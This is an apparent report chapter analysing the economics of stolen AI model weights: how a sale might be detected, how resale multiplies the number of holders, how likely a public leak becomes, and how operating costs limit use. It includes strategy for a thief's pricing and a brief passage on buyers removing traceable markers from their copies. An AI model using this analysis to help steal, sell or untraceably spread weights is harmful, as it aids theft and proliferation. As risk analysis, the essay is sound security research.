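A private sale might leave traces outside any forum. The developer's network records could show a transfer of several terabytes. An employee might show unexplained wealth, or receive cryptocurrency from an account that investigators have linked to a broker. Later, an unknown service might respond to the developer's secret phrase, or a small company might rent large servers for a model it won't name.

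Most of these signs have innocent explanations. A competitor's model might resemble the stolen one because of distillation. The fingerprint of the weights would help distinguish distillation from theft, but the competitor would have to let someone examine its file.

Forum monitoring would miss most of this evidence. Williams arranged his sales by email and encrypted messages, and the group that used Mythos didn't need to advertise. Even crimes with many victims often stay out of the news. BlackFog (2026) estimates that only one in nine ransomware attacks in the first quarter of 2026 was publicly disclosed, though the company sells protection against data theft and benefits if people think hidden attacks are common. Ransomware differs from a sale of weights, but an attack that stops a company's computers is harder to hide than a copied file.

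The absence of observed sales is stronger evidence that none took place when observers would be likely to notice one. Suppose someone initially puts the chance of a forum sale at 10 per cent and expects observers to notice four out of five such sales. If observers see none, the estimate should fall to about 2 per cent. If the person also puts the chance of a private sale at 10 per cent, but expects observers to notice only one in ten, seeing none should lower that estimate only to about 9 per cent.

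Evidence of a sale may also come too late to matter. If a developer took as long to discover the sale as Trenchant did, free models would probably have overtaken the stolen one long before then.

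## How resale would multiply the number of holders

Every buyer of stolen weights can become a seller, since copying the file costs almost nothing and nobody can enforce a promise not to sell it again. How far the file spreads therefore depends mainly on what later buyers would pay and whether holders think another sale is worth the risk.

### Why buyers expect the price to fall

The economist Ronald Coase studied a similar problem with legal goods in *Durability and Monopoly* (1972). He asked what price a seller could charge if he owned the entire supply of a good that never wore out. In his example, retold by the economics site VoxEU, one person owns all the land in the United States. The owner would like to sell part of it at a high price and keep the rest off the market. But once he has sold that part, he can make more money by selling some of the rest for less, because the lower price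 doesn't reduce what he earned from the first sale.

Buyers can predict that the price will fall, so they wait. According to the Fraser Institute's *Problems of Monopoly* (2023), this means an owner who can change his price quickly has to start at the cost of supplying one more unit, because nobody will pay more. That cost is almost zero for a copied file.

Buyers of stolen weights have a reason to buy early, because free models are catching up. The gang in the earlier example would pay up to $320,000 for four months' use. If it expects the price to fall to $100,000 next month, it should still pay up to $180,000 now, because by waiting it would lose a month's use, worth $80,000. The expected price cut therefore lowers what the thief can charge now, but not all the way to $100,000.

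McAfee and Wiseman (2008), in *Capacity Choice Counters the Coase Conjecture*, argue that Coase's result fails if the seller must pay even a little for the capacity to serve more customers, as sellers must in almost any real market. The seller then has a reason to serve customers slowly, which supports the price. A thief has no factory to expand, but finding a buyer and proving that the file is real can take weeks. Coase's argument is therefore a better guide to the direction of the price than to how low it would go.

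### What happens once a buyer can sell too

Unlike Coase's landowner, who competes only with himself, a thief also competes with any customers who resell. *Reselling Information* (Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun, 2020) models this case with one seller and two buyers who value the information equally. Pairs meet at random and split the gains from a deal evenly. If the buyers can't resell, each pays half of what the information is worth to him.

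If they can resell, the second buyer has two possible suppliers. Either supplier who fails to agree a price with him may lose the sale to the other, so both accept less. Rearranging the paper's equation gives:

*price to the second buyer = value ÷ (2 + m)*

Here *m* is the average number of times the buyer would meet each seller while the information is still valuable. The more often they meet, the closer the price gets to zero.

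The price a second buyer would pay for weights worth $320,000 depends on how often he expects to meet each seller over four months. He would pay about $107,000 if he expected only one meeting, about $53,000 if he expected one a month, and about $2,600 on a forum where they could exchange messages every day. Secrecy therefore slows resale but keeps each resale profitable, whereas an open market would quickly make the file too cheap to be worth the risk of selling.

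The first buyer would rather wait and be second. In the simple version of the model, the thief's best response is to pick one buyer and refuse to deal with anyone else until that buyer has paid. The chosen buyer then can't get the file by waiting for someone else to buy it first, so he is again willing to pay half of its value, but after that sale the thief can expect to be paid very little by anyone.

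Ali and colleagues also found a way for the seller to earn as much as if resale were impossible. She sells worthless tokens to all but one of the buyers, then sells the information to the last. The others pay for tokens because a token holder avoids being the first to buy the information, at a high price, and can get it cheaply from resellers afterwards. A thief would struggle to copy this scheme, because several criminals would have to pay an anonymous stranger before receiving anything. Ali and colleagues also assume that buyers know the seller's information is genuine.

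### Selling early, selling once or renting

A thief who understood these arguments would sell soon after the theft, to one buyer, for as much as he could get. He might also rent out the model. According to EconPort (2006), an economics teaching site, the sole supplier of a durable good earns more by renting it than by selling it, under reasonable assumptions. Tenants can switch to a cheaper lease when the price falls, so the owner, unlike a seller, loses income from existing customers whenever he cuts the price. But the theory leaves out the cost of servers and the risk that a customer works for the police, which could easily cancel out the gain for a thief.

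Coase suggested other remedies, which the Fraser Institute also describes. A seller can offer a refund if the price later falls, make the good less durable, or commit to a fixed supply. A buyer has little reason to trust a thief's promise of a refund, but can withhold any instalments still owed. Only an employee who can steal the next model sells something like a less durable good, because each new model makes the previous one less attractive.

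At least one criminal has tried to limit supply. In 2024 a forum user called "salfetka" offered the source code of INC, a ransomware program, for $300,000 and said he would sell it to no more than three buyers, according to SC Media's *Cybercriminal puts INC Ransom source code up for sale*. However, buyers had no way to check how many others he sold to, and the limit did not stop them from reselling the code.

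### How fast the number of holders could grow

A simple model shows how much the rate of resale matters. Call anyone with a copy a holder, whether or not he can run it, and suppose each holder adds *r* new holders in every period. After *k* periods, one holder has become:

*number of holders = (1 + r)^k*

If half the holders each make one sale per quarter, *r* is 0.5 and one holder becomes about five in a year. The rates in the table are assumptions because nobody has measured resale of stolen weights.

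| New holders per existing holder each quarter | Holders after one year | Holders after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 0.25 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5.1 | 26 |
| 1 | 16 | 256 |

The larger figures are probably too high even if the starting rate is right. There may not be 256 groups that want to buy a stolen model and can be trusted to stay quiet. The price also falls as holders multiply, which gives each of them less reason to sell. If *r* started at 0.5 and halved every quarter, there would be about 2.2 holders after a year instead of five. But the formula counts only sales, and a holder's employees or enemies could also steal copies.

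### The chance that somebody releases the file

Each additional holder is also another person who could make the weights public. He might do it out of spite, because a sale had fallen through, or by leaving a server open to strangers. If each holder has the same monthly chance of letting this happen, and what one does has no bearing on the others, then:

*chance of release = 1 − (1 − monthly chance)^(holders × months)*

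If each holder has a 2 per cent chance of releasing the file each month, which is also a guess, one holder has about a 22 per cent chance of releasing it within a year. With ten holders, the chance that at least one does so is 91 per cent.

| Monthly chance per holder | One holder for a year | Three holders | Ten holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6% | 17% | 45% |
| 1% | 11% | 30% | 70% |
| 2% | 22% | 52% | 91% |
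| 5% | 46% | 84% | Over 99% |

The assumption that holders act independently is probably a poor one. Holders would often find each other through the same broker or use the same software, so they might all be careful or all be careless. Suppose there is an even chance that all ten have a monthly risk of 0.1 per cent or that all ten have one of 3.9 per cent. The average monthly risk is still 2 per cent, but the chance of a release within the year falls from 91 per cent to about 55 per cent.

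The two calculations can be combined. If one holder becomes five over a year and each has a 2 per cent monthly risk of a release, the chance of a release in that year is about 39 per cent, much less than with ten holders from the start. If growth continued, the chance by the end of the second year would be about 95 per cent. Most of the danger would therefore come late, when many holders had copies but newer models would probably have overtaken a model for general use.

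### How often stolen tools are resold

No one seems to have published the rate at which buyers resell stolen exploits, databases or malware code. The available evidence consists of individual cases, and investigators are more likely to hear about goods that spread than goods a buyer kept.

In the best documented case, code that Peter Williams sold to the Russians reached a South Korean broker. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) quotes a court document that describes the code only as "being utilized" by that broker and does not explain how the firm got it. Zero Day later described the broker as reselling some of the code, and said the code had probably reached a wide range of buyers.

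One of the tools Williams sold may have had three holders by October 2024: Williams, Operation Zero and the South Korean broker. If so, and if he sold that tool in April 2022, the number of holders grew from one to three at roughly 12 per cent a quarter, close to the lowest rate in the first table. The true rate could be much higher, because he may have sold the tool later than that, and it may have had other buyers who were never discovered. Holders of exploits also have a reason to limit resale that holders of weights do not.

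Williams's buyer was also unusually likely to resell because it was a broker. The Justice Department says it openly advertised itself as a reseller of exploits to various customers, including the Russian government. A state that bought directly would probably resell less often.

Some people treat the INC ransomware as evidence that ransomware code spreads through sales. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that INC's code was on the underground market by March 2024. INC samples peaked in June and had disappeared by September, while samples of a new program, Lynx, became common in August. Criminals said the Lynx group had bought INC's code.

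Rapid7 (2024) found that the two programs were 48 per cent similar overall and that their functions, the blocks of code that carry out particular tasks, were 70.8 per cent similar. Rapid7 did not think this was enough to prove that Lynx came from INC. SC Media reported that Unit 42 made the same measurements and thought they strongly suggested that Lynx's developers had reused a considerable part of INC's code.

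Even if Unit 42 is right, the similarity doesn't prove a sale. INC's new extortion site was a possible sign of a rebranding or a split within the group, so some members may have taken the code with them. A purchase by Lynx would also be only a first sale, so it wouldn't show whether buyers resell. The evidence on databases is no stronger, because the claim that Mercor's data went to several Chinese companies comes from the sellers.

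### Which holders would resell

A holder gains from reselling the weights only if the price more than makes up for the lost business and added risk. Ali and colleagues don't model lost business, but they cite work by the economist Muto showing that it can deter buyers from reselling information.

How much a holder loses by reselling the model depends on who the buyer is. If two exploit firms use the same model to find the same flaws and sell to the same governments, the second firm's income comes largely out of the first firm's. The second firm could not afford to make up that loss, so there would be no sale. A fraud gang that targets pensioners in one country would lose nothing if the buyer targeted pensioners in another. Resale is therefore more likely between holders in different places or lines of work, as happened with the Coruna iPhone kit, which passed through three groups with different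 aims.

A holder of stolen weights can sell copies without risking the use of his own, whereas an exploit may stop working once other people have it. He also has a reason to sell quickly, because buyers will pay less each month. If he wants to recover some of his costs, he has to sell while he is still using the model himself, since there may be no buyers left by the time he has finished with it.

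Police attention discourages resale, but it may not deter the holders who are best placed to sell. If the tenth holder is careless, investigators may trace the weights back to the first, who received none of the money from the later sales. The tenth holder has little reason to consider that risk. Brokers also find ways around sanctions. The Hacker News' *Defense Contractor Employee Jailed for Selling 8 Zero-Days to Russian Broker* (2026) reports that Operation Zero's owner had set up a company in the United Arab Emirates to do business in Asia and the Middle East, probably to get around restrictions on Russian bank accounts.

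States have more to lose. Banerjee points out that a government would suffer diplomatically if the world learned it had stolen an American frontier model. AI companies would probably tighten their security in response, so a state that hoped to steal the next model as well would have a good reason not to let a copy of this one circulate.

Resellers also have to consider whether someone could trace the copy. *Inside the story of the US defense contractor who leaked hacking tools* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) reports from a court document that Williams cleaned the code before sending it, but his employer recognised a component that an unauthorised vendor was selling. The component still contained company-specific data that matched the employer's records.

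That kind of match shows where a file came from, but not which buyer passed it on. A marker that the developer trains into a model has the same limitation, because every stolen copy contains it. To identify a reseller, the thief would have to put a different marker in each buyer's copy. He could then stop supplying anyone whose copy turned up elsewhere, but that threat wouldn't deter buyers if he had only one model to sell. Buyers who suspected a marker could compare their copies or train the model further in the hope of removing it.

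Some resale seems likely if the first buyer is a broker or a criminal group, and unlikely if it is a state that wants the model for its own use. The thief's choice of first buyer probably affects the number of holders more than anything the thief does afterwards.

### Copies that nobody runs

Fewer people can use the model than hold a copy of it. An operator, meaning a holder with the hardware and skill to run the model, needs servers that cost about $23,000 a month for a trillion-parameter model. A holder who only stores the file can keep it for years at almost no cost.

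An analyst at the Russian security firm Solar told Vedomosti that a ready-made service can be better value, so many criminals who held stolen weights might never run them. Those most likely to do so already run large models, and may include the skilled forum members who are moving towards open-weight models, according to Help Net Security. They would already know most of what they needed to run stolen weights, but they would also find it easiest to use a free model instead.

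A holder who can't afford to rent a server today could wait for rents to fall. Suppose the stolen model would be worth $15,000 a month more to him than a free one, but would cost $23,000 a month to run. If rents fell by an assumed 30 per cent a year, he would break even after about 14 months. Free models would probably have caught up long before then. Even in hacking, they would take at most 13 months, according to an estimate reported by Kommersant. For him to break even within four months, rents would have to fall at about 72 per cent a year.

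Waiting is therefore usually a bad plan for a holder who wants a better general model. Sudden access to free computing power, such as a hacked company's servers, could make a stored copy useful sooner, but the holder would have to get that access while the model was still better than the alternatives.

### General models and withheld abilities

Resale would increase the number of people with the stolen model until a free model of equal ability ended the demand for stolen copies. The next table shows how far resale would spread the stolen model before then, starting with one holder. It assumes a 2 per cent monthly chance of release per holder and compares fast resale (*r* = 0.5 a quarter) with slow resale (*r* = 0.1).

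| Months until an equal free model | Holders, fast resale | Chance of earlier release | Holders, slow resale | Chance of earlier release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 9% | 1.1 | 8% |
| 6 | 2.3 | 14% | 1.2 | 12% |
| 13 | 5.1 | 45% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 24 | 26 | 95% | 2.1 | 50% |

Free models catch up with a general model in about four months on average, well before resale would be likely to spread a stolen one widely. By then the thief might have sold one copy or none. Even if he sold one on the first day, so that there were two holders from the start, the chance of a release within four months would be only about 17 per cent under fast resale. Copies that circulated later would add little to what people could already download.

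Resale could continue slightly longer for a model with a withheld hacking ability, but probably not long enough to produce a large number of holders. In 2026 free models came close to the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview about half a year after Anthropic announced it. A holder might also be less willing to share such a model than an ordinary one, because other holders could find the same software flaws, and nobody could use a flaw once the software maker fixed it. The main danger during those months would come from the first few operators.

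The result could be different for a dangerous ability that free models did not acquire for years. This might happen if open-weight developers kept it out of their models, for example by removing material on biological weapons from the training data. Resale would then have time to produce many holders, and a public release would become likely even if each holder posed only a modest risk per year. Stored copies would also matter, because they would become cheaper to run over time without becoming obsolete.

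Hardware costs would offer much less protection in that case. A fraud gang needs a model every day, but someone seeking help with one dangerous project might need it for only a week, and renting a server for that long would cost about $5,400. Nearly any holder who could find a competent engineer could then become an operator.
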